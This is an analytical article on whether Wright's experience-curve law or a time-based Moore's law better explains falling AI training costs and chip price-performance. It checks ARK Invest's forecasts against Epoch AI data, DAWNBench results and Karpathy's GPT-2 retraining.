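# Wright's law applied to AI training costs and chip price-performance

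## Wright's law and how it differs from Moore's law

Wright's law, also called the experience curve, is the claim that a product's unit cost falls by a constant percentage with every doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Moore's law, in its generalised form, is the claim that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. For many products the two fit past data about equally well, but their explanations for the fall differ. In AI, the difference affects forecasts of both costs and timing. The investment firm ARK Invest uses Wright's law to forecast the cost of training AI models. If the law holds, computing gets cheaper because companies make more of it, so a slump in chip orders would slow the fall and a building boom would speed it up, whereas neither would have any effect if cost depended only on time.

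The law is named after Theodore Wright, an engineer at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, who in 1936 published a study of how the quantity produced affected the cost of airplanes. When he plotted cost against the total number of planes built, on logarithmic axes, he got roughly a straight line. Labour time per plane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. According to *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020), his conjecture covered only a given model of airplane built in a given plant. Later writers extended it to whole industries.

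A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law:

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, C(x) is the cost of the x-th unit, C₁ is the cost of the first, and the exponent b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, equals 1 − 2^(−b). At Wright's 20%, b is about 0.32. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in cumulative production, reduce cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its initial level. Each doubling takes more units than the last but lowers the unit cost by the same percentage, so going from 10,000 planes to 20,000 has the same percentage effect as going from one plane to two.

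Moore's law began as the statement that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles about every two years. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses a broader version, that cost falls exponentially over time, because it allows comparison across technologies.

### What counts as a unit in AI

Developers train most large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s is how many it performs per second. Price-performance is a chip's speed per dollar of its price, usually adjusted for inflation. For example, a chip that costs $25,000 and performs 10^15 FLOP/s delivers 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar.

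Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Algorithmic progress occurs when researchers find better methods, which can reduce the compute needed for the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *AI and Efficiency*, found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, had halved every 16 months since 2012.

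"The cost of training AI" can therefore mean two things that move in opposite directions. Fixed-performance cost is the cost of training a model to a level that an earlier model already reached. It falls when operations get cheaper or when fewer are needed. Frontier training cost is the cost of training the most compute-intensive models at a given time, and it rises whenever developers add compute faster than its price falls. Wright's law concerns the cost per unit, so total spending can grow even while the law holds.

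### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that its logarithm rises at a constant rate r and x(t) = x₀·e^(rt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

C(t) = C₁ · x₀^(−b) · e^(−b·r·t)

which is an exponential fall in time at the rate b·r. That is exactly the form of the generalised Moore's law. Anyone with only the cost record and the calendar would see a steady yearly decline and have no means of telling which law produced it. The technology scholar Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

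The two laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. At a 20% learning rate, cost falls 20% a year if cumulative production doubles yearly, but only about 7% a year if it doubles every three years. After a decade, cost is at 11% of its starting level in the first case and about 48% in the second. A time trend fitted during the fast years, as in Moore's law, would predict 11% in both cases. The gap is even wider if annual output stays flat. A factory with ten years of constant production behind it takes another ten years to double its cumulative output, then twenty to double it again. Under Wright's law, the yearly percentage fall in cost therefore shrinks, while under Moore's law it stays the same.

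### Tests on past costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared the rival formulas on 62 technologies, from chemicals and energy to computer hardware, with between 10 and 39 years of data each. They tested each formula by hindcasting, which meant that for each past year they fitted it only to earlier data, forecast the later costs, and measured the error on a logarithmic scale.

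The comparison covered six formulas. Three were Moore's law, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year lag. In the fourth, due to Goddard, cost depends on annual output, and so on economies of scale. The fifth combined annual with cumulative production, and the sixth, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined cumulative production with time. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind and somewhat worse at long horizons, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Errors varied about ten times as much between the datasets for different technologies as between formulas.

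Nordhaus's formula was the only one tested that was designed to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. They took this as a sign of how hard the two effects are to separate. In almost every dataset, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the exponents they measured for Wright's law clustered tightly around the values that Sahal's argument predicts.

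In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test on 51 products, using a method that forecasts a range of likely costs. They fitted models of yearly cost changes to six-year windows of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though its forecasts had the large advantage of using actual future cumulative production, which a real forecaster would not know.

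They also worked out why. Measuring the exponent b well requires cumulative production to grow unevenly, so that cost can be seen responding, but a running total smooths out fluctuations in annual production. If annual production grows at an average rate g with volatility σ, the volatility of growth in the cumulative total is roughly σ·√(g/2) when g is small. At 10% growth a year, that is less than a quarter of σ. Cumulative production therefore grows almost steadily and closely tracks the passage of time. For solar panels, multiplying the exponent of 0.38 by the growth rate of cumulative production gives a fall in cost of 12.09% a year in logarithmic terms, and the directly measured fall was 12.13%.

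Neither study settles the matter for products in general. Lafond and colleagues drew their data largely from published experience curves and kept only products whose output had grown, which favours products that fit the curve. They also cite conflicting findings. Alberth found in 2008 that the experience curve was far better than a time trend, whereas Magee and co-workers found in 2016 that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

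### Does making more cause the fall in cost?

The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law hardly affects a forecast that assumes business as usual, but it matters a great deal when predicting what would happen if production sped up or stalled. A good fit to past data is not enough to justify using either law for that kind of prediction.

One problem with estimating Wright's law is that falling costs can also cause production to rise. Lower prices increase demand and therefore production, so cost can fall as cumulative production grows even if nobody learned anything. A model by Nordhaus, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer set out, quantifies this effect. In the model, cost falls at a rate a each year for outside reasons, demand grows at a rate d on its own, and each 1% cut in price raises demand by ε%. If the true learning exponent is zero, a regression of cost on cumulative production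 will still give an exponent of a/(a·ε + d). With a and d both at 10% a year and ε at 1, that exponent is 0.5, which implies a learning rate of 29% when the true rate is zero.

A curve with cumulative production as its only input also attributes the results of research to production, because firms with growing sales usually spend more on research. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that such curves therefore overstate learning-by-doing, the gains that come from the work of production itself. Defenders of the law can reasonably answer that cumulative production is a stand-in for accumulated effort, since a large market makes research worth paying for. The law then depends on firms continuing to turn sales into research, and it doesn't account for research that comes from elsewhere.

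Economies of scale are a third possible explanation, since a bigger plant may be cheaper to run per unit regardless of how much it has made before. In the hindcasts, Goddard's rule, which predicts cost from annual output, did clearly worse than the other rules at short horizons. This is some evidence that cumulative production carries information that annual output lacks. But Goddard's rule was not much worse overall, and Nagy and colleagues concluded that scale probably matters too.

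Wright's law and Moore's law are easier to tell apart when demand does not depend on price and production does not grow smoothly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such a case in American arms production during the Second World War, when battlefield needs determined orders and output rose sharply, levelled off and then fell. For example, monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following spring, yet the labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously, in line with cumulative production.

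They assembled three datasets and estimated the effects of experience and a time trend together. The learning rates below are converted from their exponents.

| Data | Measure of cost | Learning rate once time is included | Share of the cost fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Labour hours per unit | about 14% | 33% |
| 523 military products | Unit cost, early and late in the war | about 4% | 60% |
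| War Department contracts | Price indices | about 7% | 54% |

Experience and time thus account for roughly equal shares of the fall in costs, and the published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. Monthly output explained almost nothing more once experience and time were included, which is evidence against economies of scale as the main explanation. In the labour data, one standard regression on experience alone gives a learning rate of 20%, the same as Wright's, so leaving out time inflates the estimate.

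The labour series provide the strongest evidence of the three. In the contract data, the experience effect was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when each series could have its own time trend. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no data on research spending by product, so their measured effect of experience still includes the effect of any research that grew along with output. They also cite Mishina's study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber, where productivity stopped rising when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with Ford's armoured car. Much of the wartime output was also mass-produced to fixed designs, unlike the output of an industry that replaces its product every few years.

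The best-known study of learning in the chip industry is Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994). It uses quarterly figures from 1974 to 1992 for 32 firms making DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, across seven generations of chip. Practice lowers costs by reducing defects. As much as 90% of output may be defective early in a chip's life, and the share can fall below 10% as firms gain experience. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred each firm's costs from market prices and market shares. Learning rates ranged from 10% to 27% and averaged 20%, and a firm learned about three times as much from a chip of its own as from a chip made by a rival.

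Irwin and Klenow could not control for research that firms did after production started. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* suggests that this gap is serious, because it attributes the learning curve in chip plants to deliberate work on raising yields rather than to volume itself. An earlier study by Gruber found no significant learning in DRAM once it included time and current output, but Irwin and Klenow report that their simpler regressions still showed learning after they added a time variable. More recently, in *Industrial Subsidies When There Is Learning-by-Doing*, Thurk, Goldberg and colleagues used confidential prices from foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, and found robust signs of learning across production technologies.

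Irwin and Klenow found that experience with an older chip lowered the cost of its successor in only two of the seven generations, and then only marginally. Of their results, this is the most awkward for long-run forecasts. The 37-year DRAM series that Lafond and colleagues used spans many generations, yet its exponent is equivalent to a fall of about 38% per doubling, nearly twice the average within a single generation. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but practice on the production line can hardly explain the extra fall if so little of it carries over to the next generation. Research into new designs and processes seems a better explanation.

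## ARK Invest's forecasts of AI training cost

ARK Invest is an American investment firm, run by Cathie Wood, that buys shares in companies working on new technology and publishes the research behind its investments. Much of that research rests on Wright's law, which ARK uses to predict when a product will reach a mass market, according to Fortune (2023). ARK also has a financial interest in its AI forecasts. ARK Invest's *ARK Venture Fund Semi-Annual Report* (2023) lists shares in the chip maker Nvidia and a $400,000 stake in MosaicML, a start-up that sold tools for training AI models cheaply. The same fund invested in OpenAI in April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, and the sales page for ARK Invest's *ARK Venture Fund* now advertises exposure to OpenAI, Anthropic and Databricks. These holdings are a good reason to check ARK's calculations, though they don't make the forecasts wrong.

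### The 2020 forecast and ResNet-50

ARK Invest's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* (May 2020) reported that training costs had fallen roughly tenfold per year. Training ResNet-50, a neural network that labels photographs, on rented cloud machines cost about $1,000 in 2017 and $10 in 2019, and ARK expected it to cost $1 by the end of 2020. The paper attributed a 16-fold gain to hardware and an 8-fold gain to software, which multiply to 128, close to the hundredfold fall in cost. The forecast relates cost to time rather than to cumulative production, so it is a generalised Moore's law and not an application of Wright's law.

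ARK conceded that the chips had become more expensive. The price of Nvidia's data-centre GPU had tripled over three generations, and Amazon had not cut the rent on machines with Nvidia's V100 chip since introducing them in 2017. Computing per dollar had increased only because the chips were so much faster.

The ResNet-50 prices came from DAWNBench, a Stanford contest in which entrants trained an image classifier to 93% accuracy and reported the cloud bill. Prices fell steeply at first and then slowly, rather than by a steady factor of ten. Stanford DAWN lists an October 2017 run at $1,112.64, but for that run the organisers trained a larger network, ResNet-152, for ten days on K80 chips, a 2014 design. A ResNet-50 run cost $358.22 in January 2018 and $82.07 in March. The best price was $12.60 by September 2018 and $7.43 by March 2020, according to Stanford DAWN's ranking. Cost therefore fell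 88-fold in eleven months and then only about 30% a year. Reaching $1 by December 2020 would have taken another sevenfold fall in nine months. Most of the early drop was a one-time gain, as entrants improved on a slow baseline that ran on old chips.

The contest also counted only the run that reached the target, so it left out the cost of finding the fast recipe. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI coding agents spent two weeks looking for faster ways to train a small language model. They made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. At $3 an hour, a going rate for the older H100, the search would cost about $42,000. Anyone who copies a published recipe can fairly ignore this expense, but a forecaster who expects training costs to keep falling can't, because somebody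 has to keep paying for the search.

### Relative compute units

By late 2022 ARK Invest had moved to Wright's law, which requires counting units of output. A 2022 chip does far more work than a 2014 one, so instead of counting chips, ARK defined its own measure of AI hardware output, the relative compute unit (RCU), with Nvidia's K80 set equal to 1. It then estimated the cost of owning each chip for three years, including power and cooling, and divided that cost by the chip's RCUs.

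| Nvidia chip | Year | RCUs | Estimated price | Three-year cost per RCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 1 | $5,000 | $11,408 |
| P100 | 2016 | 3 | $10,500 | $5,280 |
| V100 | 2018 | 12 | $12,000 | $1,601 |
| A100 | 2020 | 38 | $15,000 | $620 |
| H100 | 2022 | 587 | $19,500 | $59 |

ARK used industry figures and Nvidia's accounts to estimate how many RCUs Nvidia had produced, then plotted cost per RCU against cumulative production. Cost fell 37.5% with each doubling of cumulative production, which ARK equated with a fall of 48% a year. The two figures agree if cumulative production doubled about 1.4 times a year.

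ARK's estimate of the annual fall in cost depends heavily on the H100, and would be 38% instead of 48% if the series stopped at the A100. ARK rated the H100 at 15 times the A100, although in ARK's own tables its peak speed is 6.4 times as high and its memory bandwidth about twice as high. The peak speeds are not quite comparable, because the H100's is for 8-bit arithmetic and the A100's is for 16-bit. ARK described the RCU as the combined effect of such advances but gave no formula for combining them.

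A more basic problem is that chip performance affects both axes of the plot. Doubling a chip's speed halves the cost per RCU and also doubles the RCUs each chip adds to the total. Suppose Nvidia sold the same number of chips at the same price in every generation, and each generation ran twice as fast as the last. Cumulative RCUs would soon double with each generation while cost per RCU halved, so the plot would show a learning rate of about 50% even if experience had not caused the speed-ups. Some of ARK's 37.5% may be real learning, but the good fit is weak evidence for it.

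ARK extended the curve to 2030 and forecast that computing power equal to one K80, which cost about $11,000 in 2014, would cost 5 cents. The cost would have to fall from $59 by 59% a year, faster than the historical 48%. At a 37.5% decline per doubling of cumulative RCUs, this would require about 15 doublings in eight years, a more than 30,000-fold increase. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how much hardware the industry builds.

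### Adding software

In *Big Ideas 2023*, that year's edition of its annual research report, ARK added software to the model. It took the amount of compute that a model of a given quality needs, and plotted that against cumulative RCUs as well. The method then has three steps:

1. Fit one curve for the cost of an RCU and another for the compute needed, both against cumulative RCUs.
2. Forecast RCU production, which turns each fall per doubling into a fall per year. ARK got 57% for hardware and 47% for software.
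3. Combine the two into a yearly fall in training cost, which ARK put at 70%.

The last step contains an error. The cost of a training run is the price of a unit of compute times the number of units, so the fractions that remain after each year's fall have to be multiplied. Multiplying 0.43 by 0.53 leaves 23% of the previous year's cost, a fall of 77% rather than 70%. Over eight years, the cost would fall about 137,000-fold at 77% a year, compared with about 15,000-fold at 70%.

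In 2024, ARK Invest lowered its estimate of the annual decline in hardware cost to 53% and kept software at 47%. Together these leave 25% of the training cost after a year, which is consistent with the 75% decline it reported. ARK's newsletter repeated the 75% and attributed roughly half of the decline to hardware and half to software. *Expectations For Artificial Intelligence*, a page of ARK's *Big Ideas 2024*, forecasts that training cost will fall more than 40,000-fold by 2030. That is faster than 75% a year, which would give about 16,000-fold over seven years. Reaching 40,000-fold from 2023 would take 78% a year.

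ARK has kept to the same yearly rate since. According to ForkLog, ARK's *Big Ideas 2026*, published in January, put the annual fall in costs at 75% for training and 95% for inference (running a finished model). In May 2026, on the Milken Institute panel *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, Wood said that combined hardware and software costs fall 54% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that training costs fall 75%. If the 75% is per year, the two figures imply that cumulative production doubles about 1.8 times a year.

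On the same panel, the writer Sebastian Mallaby doubted that costs were coming down when capital spending on AI was "off the charts". Wood replied that Wright's law is about units. Her figure is the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year.

### The GPT-3 example

ARK illustrated its 2023 forecast with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It put the cost of training a model of that quality at $4.6 million in 2020. For 2022 it gave a forecast of $740,000 and an "actual" cost of $450,000, and for 2030 it forecast $30. The 2030 figure is $450,000 × 0.3⁸, a 70% decline each year for eight years. With the 77% annual decline that ARK's components imply, it would be about $3.

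The $4.6 million figure for training GPT-3 is an outside estimate, not OpenAI's actual bill. It comes from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post by Chuan Li for the cloud company Lambda. Li assumed that a V100 chip performs 28 trillion operations a second, so one chip would need 355 years to perform the 3.14 × 10²³ operations that GPT-3 required. He priced that time at Lambda's rate of $1.50 an hour, for a single run with no failed attempts.

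The $450,000 figure was a projection by MosaicML. ARK's fund had bought its stake in the company on 23 September 2022, at about the time MosaicML was preparing the announcement. In *Mosaic LLMs*, Venigalla and Li proposed a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, but with about twice as much training text. They had measured how fast such a model trained on MosaicML's machines, but had not finished training it. They expected it to match GPT-3 based on a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data. MosaicML released a 30-billion-parameter model in June 2023 and said it surpassed the original GPT-3, according to SiliconANGLE's *MosaicML releases open-source 30B parameter AI model for enterprise applications* (2023). The expectation about quality therefore seems to have been reasonable,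 though this evidence comes from MosaicML, which was selling the training service.

The cost falls about tenfold between the two estimates, or 69% a year. The new recipe used 65% less compute, which cut the cost by a factor of 2.9. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from faster chips and from running them closer to their peak speed. The price of a chip-hour did not fall. Venigalla and Li reported using a little over 40% of their A100 chips' peak speed. At 40%, the run would take about 244,000 chip-hours at roughly $1.84 each, compared with Lambda's $1.50 for the older V100.

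### Is the rate about right?

A better test would be to retrain an old model to a measured standard at a known price. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has done this for GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) put the original cost at $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 he beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for $73, using eight H100s for about three hours.

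That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 60% a year. If the cost had fallen at ARK's rate of 70% a year, the run would have cost about $9, and at 75%, less than $3. The saving again came mostly from using fewer chip-hours, which fell about 220-fold, while the price per chip-hour fell less than threefold. Karpathy thinks 60% is an underestimate. By March the run took only two hours, according to *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026). At the same rental price, a two-hour run costs about $48, which raises the yearly rate of decline only to about 62%.

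GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so savings at its size may not carry over to larger models. Still, it is the best like-for-like comparison available, and it suggests that ARK's predicted rate of decline is somewhat too fast. If GPT-3's training cost fell 60% a year from $450,000, it would be about $295 in 2030, ten times ARK's forecast.

ARK's 47% annual decline for software looks too slow compared with a recent estimate of algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means the compute needed for a given result falls 83% annually. ARK's rate is much closer to Hernandez and Brown's older finding for image recognition, where the compute needed halved every 16 months, or fell about 41% a year. ARK's hardware rate, a 53% annual cost decline, looks too fast. Epoch AI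 finds that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, equivalent to a 33% annual cost decline.

Combining Epoch's hardware figure with ARK's software figure implies that training costs fall 64% a year, close to Karpathy's result. Combining Epoch's figure with the estimate from Ho and colleagues gives 89%. ARK's 75% sits between the two, so it is defensible as a rough yearly rate, perhaps because an overestimate for hardware offsets an underestimate for software. The $30 forecast is much harder to defend. Over eight years, a 60% yearly fall cuts the cost about 1,500-fold and an 89% fall cuts it about 40 million-fold, so the evidence hardly constrains the cost in 2030.

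### Does chip production explain the fall?

ARK could be right about how fast costs fall even if Wright's law is not the reason. Its hardware curve is based on five chips whose cumulative output grew fairly steadily, so Wright's law and a simple time trend would fit the data about equally well. The software curve is harder to justify, because making more chips does not by itself lead to better training methods.

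ARK's examples of software progress are mostly the work of researchers. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) cites Flash Attention 2, a program that speeds up training 2.8-fold by handling one step of the calculation more efficiently, and Chinchilla scaling, the finding that developers had been training models that were too large on too little data. MosaicML achieved its 65% saving by applying the same finding. Karpathy took most of his improvements from a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small model quickly.

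ARK has some reason to link software gains to cumulative RCUs, because researchers need chips to test ideas and can run more experiments when there are more chips. The Prime Intellect agents used 14,000 chip-hours to find a slightly better recipe. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, treats progress in such contests as evidence of how much AI agents can speed up AI research, which would tie software progress more closely to compute. But this supports plotting software gains against the compute that researchers use. Cumulative RCUs are a poor substitute if researchers' share of compute changes, or if a good idea spreads freely to everyone.

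Growth in cumulative production explains the DAWNBench record poorly. If cost falls 54% per doubling, as Wood says, an 88-fold fall would require almost six doublings, or a 55-fold rise in cumulative RCUs, within eleven months. ARK's 2022 fit implies that cumulative RCUs grow about 2.6-fold a year. The fall in cost then slowed sharply, without a matching halt in chip production. One contest is a small sample, and Wright's law is meant to describe long-run averages, but one would expect bursts like this when people start competing on a neglected problem.

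If chip production changes pace, the forecast depends on whether production drives the whole fall in training cost or only the hardware part. Suppose cumulative RCUs began to double once a year instead of 1.8 times. On ARK's combined curve, training cost would then fall by 54% a year instead of 75%. If software kept cutting costs by 47% a year and only the hardware part followed production, training cost would fall by about 65% a year. After four years, training the same model would cost about three times as much on the combined curve as it would if software improved independently of production.

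## The record of AI chip price-performance

The usual baseline for chip price-performance comes from a 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They merged two existing datasets, removed duplicates and dropped chips older than 2006, whose speeds they could not verify. That left 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the newest from 2021. They divided each chip's speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend to the results by release date. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of about 33% a year. This doubling time was close to the 2.5 years that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had assumed in a 2020 forecast of AI timelines.

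Price-performance doubled faster, every 2.07 years, for the 26 chips in the dataset used to train well-known models. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu put little weight on the difference because the interval was wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years, and AI labs may have started buying better chips. The doubling time was longer, at 2.95 years, for the chips with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month.

All these figures use speeds for 32-bit arithmetic. Chips can usually do 16-bit arithmetic faster, at some loss of precision, and by 2022 developers commonly trained models with 16-bit numbers or a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu chose 32-bit because they had far more data for it. Only 91 of their GPUs had both a price and a usable 16-bit speed. The price-performance of those GPUs doubled every 2.30 years, which was not significantly different from the main result.

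The study counts each GPU model once, regardless of how many were sold, and its only explanatory variable is the date. It therefore measures a generalised Moore's law, and it can't test Wright's law because it has no production figures.

### The record since 2023

Epoch AI published a newer estimate in 2026 that weights chips by what buyers spent on them. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it adds up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold and divides by their total price:

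performance per dollar = Σ (performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

The estimate covers 24 chip models and measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so multiplying by the number of bits makes different number formats comparable. Inflation-adjusted performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

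Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation, which includes the H100. The data cover little more than one change of generation, so the average growth rate would be quite different if the period had started or ended a year earlier.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected specifications for 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025. They found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year and 32-bit speed per dollar grew 31.3%. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips, so the per-dollar analysis leaves out about a third of them.

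| Study | Chips | Years | Yearly growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in AI research, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 40% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% |

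The estimates from the two 2026 studies are closer than they appear in the table, because Del Sozzo and colleagues didn't adjust for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch's 49% becomes 45%.

Individual chips have become much more expensive. In the Nvidia data, release prices rose 14.8% a year, doubling about every five years, and the price of each year's most powerful chip doubled every 3.4 years. The cost per operation has fallen, but if cost were measured per chip, as Wright measured it per airplane, it would rise with cumulative production and the learning rate would be negative.

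### An illustrative Wright's law fit

Epoch fitted only a time trend, but its figures are enough for a rough Wright's law calculation, offered here as an illustration and not as Epoch's own result. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. When sales grow at a steady exponential rate, cumulative production grows at the same rate, so the exponent is

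b = ln 1.49 / ln 3.3 ≈ 0.33

and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.33), or about 21%. Pairing the opposite ends of the two intervals gives anything from 14% to 30%.

The result is close to Wright's 20% for airplanes and to Irwin and Klenow's average for memory chips, but this only weakly supports the law. The calculation derives the exponent from two growth rates, so under steady growth it would give a learning rate even if production had no effect on cost.

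The forecasts of the two laws now differ because production growth has slowed. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. If growth in cumulative production also settles at 2.5-fold a year, the fitted Wright's law curve predicts that price-performance gains will slow to about 36% a year (a factor of 2.5^0.33). Moore's law predicts that they will stay at 49%. After five years, a dollar would buy 4.6 times as much performance under Wright's law and 7.3 times as much under Moore's law.

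It will take years of data to see which is right. The cumulative total responds slowly to a change in sales, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute still tripled in 2025. The lower end of the confidence interval around the current estimate is 36%, so three more years of equally uneven data could hardly distinguish 36% from 49%.

The uneven growth so far doesn't show which law fits better either. Epoch's sales data imply that cumulative compute at least quadrupled between early 2023 and mid-2024. At a 21% learning rate, the cost per operation should have fallen by more than a third, and a steady 49% trend predicts about the same fall. It actually fell by less than a tenth. Both laws describe averages over several chip generations, and both are far off on the timing of any one generation.

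The record over nine years fits Wright's law less well. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful. Epoch AI therefore rates it about 37 times as cost-effective, which is again a gain of 49% a year. But the A100 of 2020 already offered about ten times the P100's performance per dollar, judging by Epoch's quarterly figures, so gains ran at nearly 80% a year up to 2020 and about 30% a year afterwards. Production growth seems to have sped up instead, from the roughly 2.6-fold a year implied by ARK's curve up to 2022 to Epoch's figure of 3.3-fold a year since.

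Three chips are a small sample, and much of the early gain came from a change of design. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute a roughly tenfold increase in 16-bit speed to tensor cores and the 16-bit hardware that Nvidia had introduced a year earlier. Both seem to have come more from research than from practice in making chips, although a growing market for AI gave Nvidia a reason to develop them.

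### Total spending and ARK's 54%

Cathie Wood's figure of 54% per doubling is far above the fitted 21%. Spending on chips offers a way to check it that doesn't depend on the details of the fit. Spending in a given period is the cost per unit times the number of units sold. If sales and cumulative production both grow at a rate r, then under Wright's law

spending ∝ x^(−b) · e^(rt) ∝ e^((1−b)·r·t)

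Spending rises only if b is below 1, which means a learning rate below 50%. Above 50%, the price falls so quickly that buyers spend less each year even though they buy more.

Quarterly spending on AI chips, summed from Epoch AI's figures, rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. At a learning rate of 54% (b = 1.12), with compute sales growing 3.3-fold a year, spending would have shrunk about 13% a year, to roughly $2.5 billion a quarter.

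Uneven sales growth can't explain the gap. Epoch's sales data put cumulative compute at about 0.4 million H100-equivalents in early 2023, not counting chips sold before 2022. By early 2026 the total was over 15 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Even if the older chips doubled the starting figure, a 54% learning rate would have cut the cost per operation more than 25-fold, whereas Epoch measured a fall of about 2.5-fold.

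ARK's earlier rate of 37.5%, for hardware alone, passes the spending test because it is below 50%, but it still looks too high. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, it implies that performance per dollar more than doubles annually.

Wood's 54% figure is for hardware and software costs together, while cumulative production counts only hardware. The spending test needs the same unit on both sides, so it rules out 54% as a learning rate for chips but not as a combined rate. Adding ARK's 47% yearly fall for software to Epoch's hardware trend gives a combined learning rate of 45%, and adding the sixfold yearly gain estimated by Ho and colleagues instead gives 72%. ARK's 54% falls between them, but only because it attributes all the progress in software to chip production.

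Counting chips instead of compute can also produce a high learning rate, because the number of chips grows more slowly. Nvidia sold about 220,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2022 and just over a million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales data. The number of chips sold grew 4.7-fold, while their total compute grew 32-fold. Compute can also outgrow chip numbers within a single quarter. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice as much compute, as Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

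In every row of the table below, performance per dollar rises 49% a year, and only the measure of production changes. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| What counts as production | Yearly growth | Exponent b | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute sold | 3.3-fold | 0.33 | 21% |
| Nvidia AI chips sold | 1.67-fold | 0.78 | 42% |
| A total that grows 43% a year | 1.43-fold | 1.12 | 54% |
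| A total that grows 20% a year | 1.2-fold | 2.19 | 78% |

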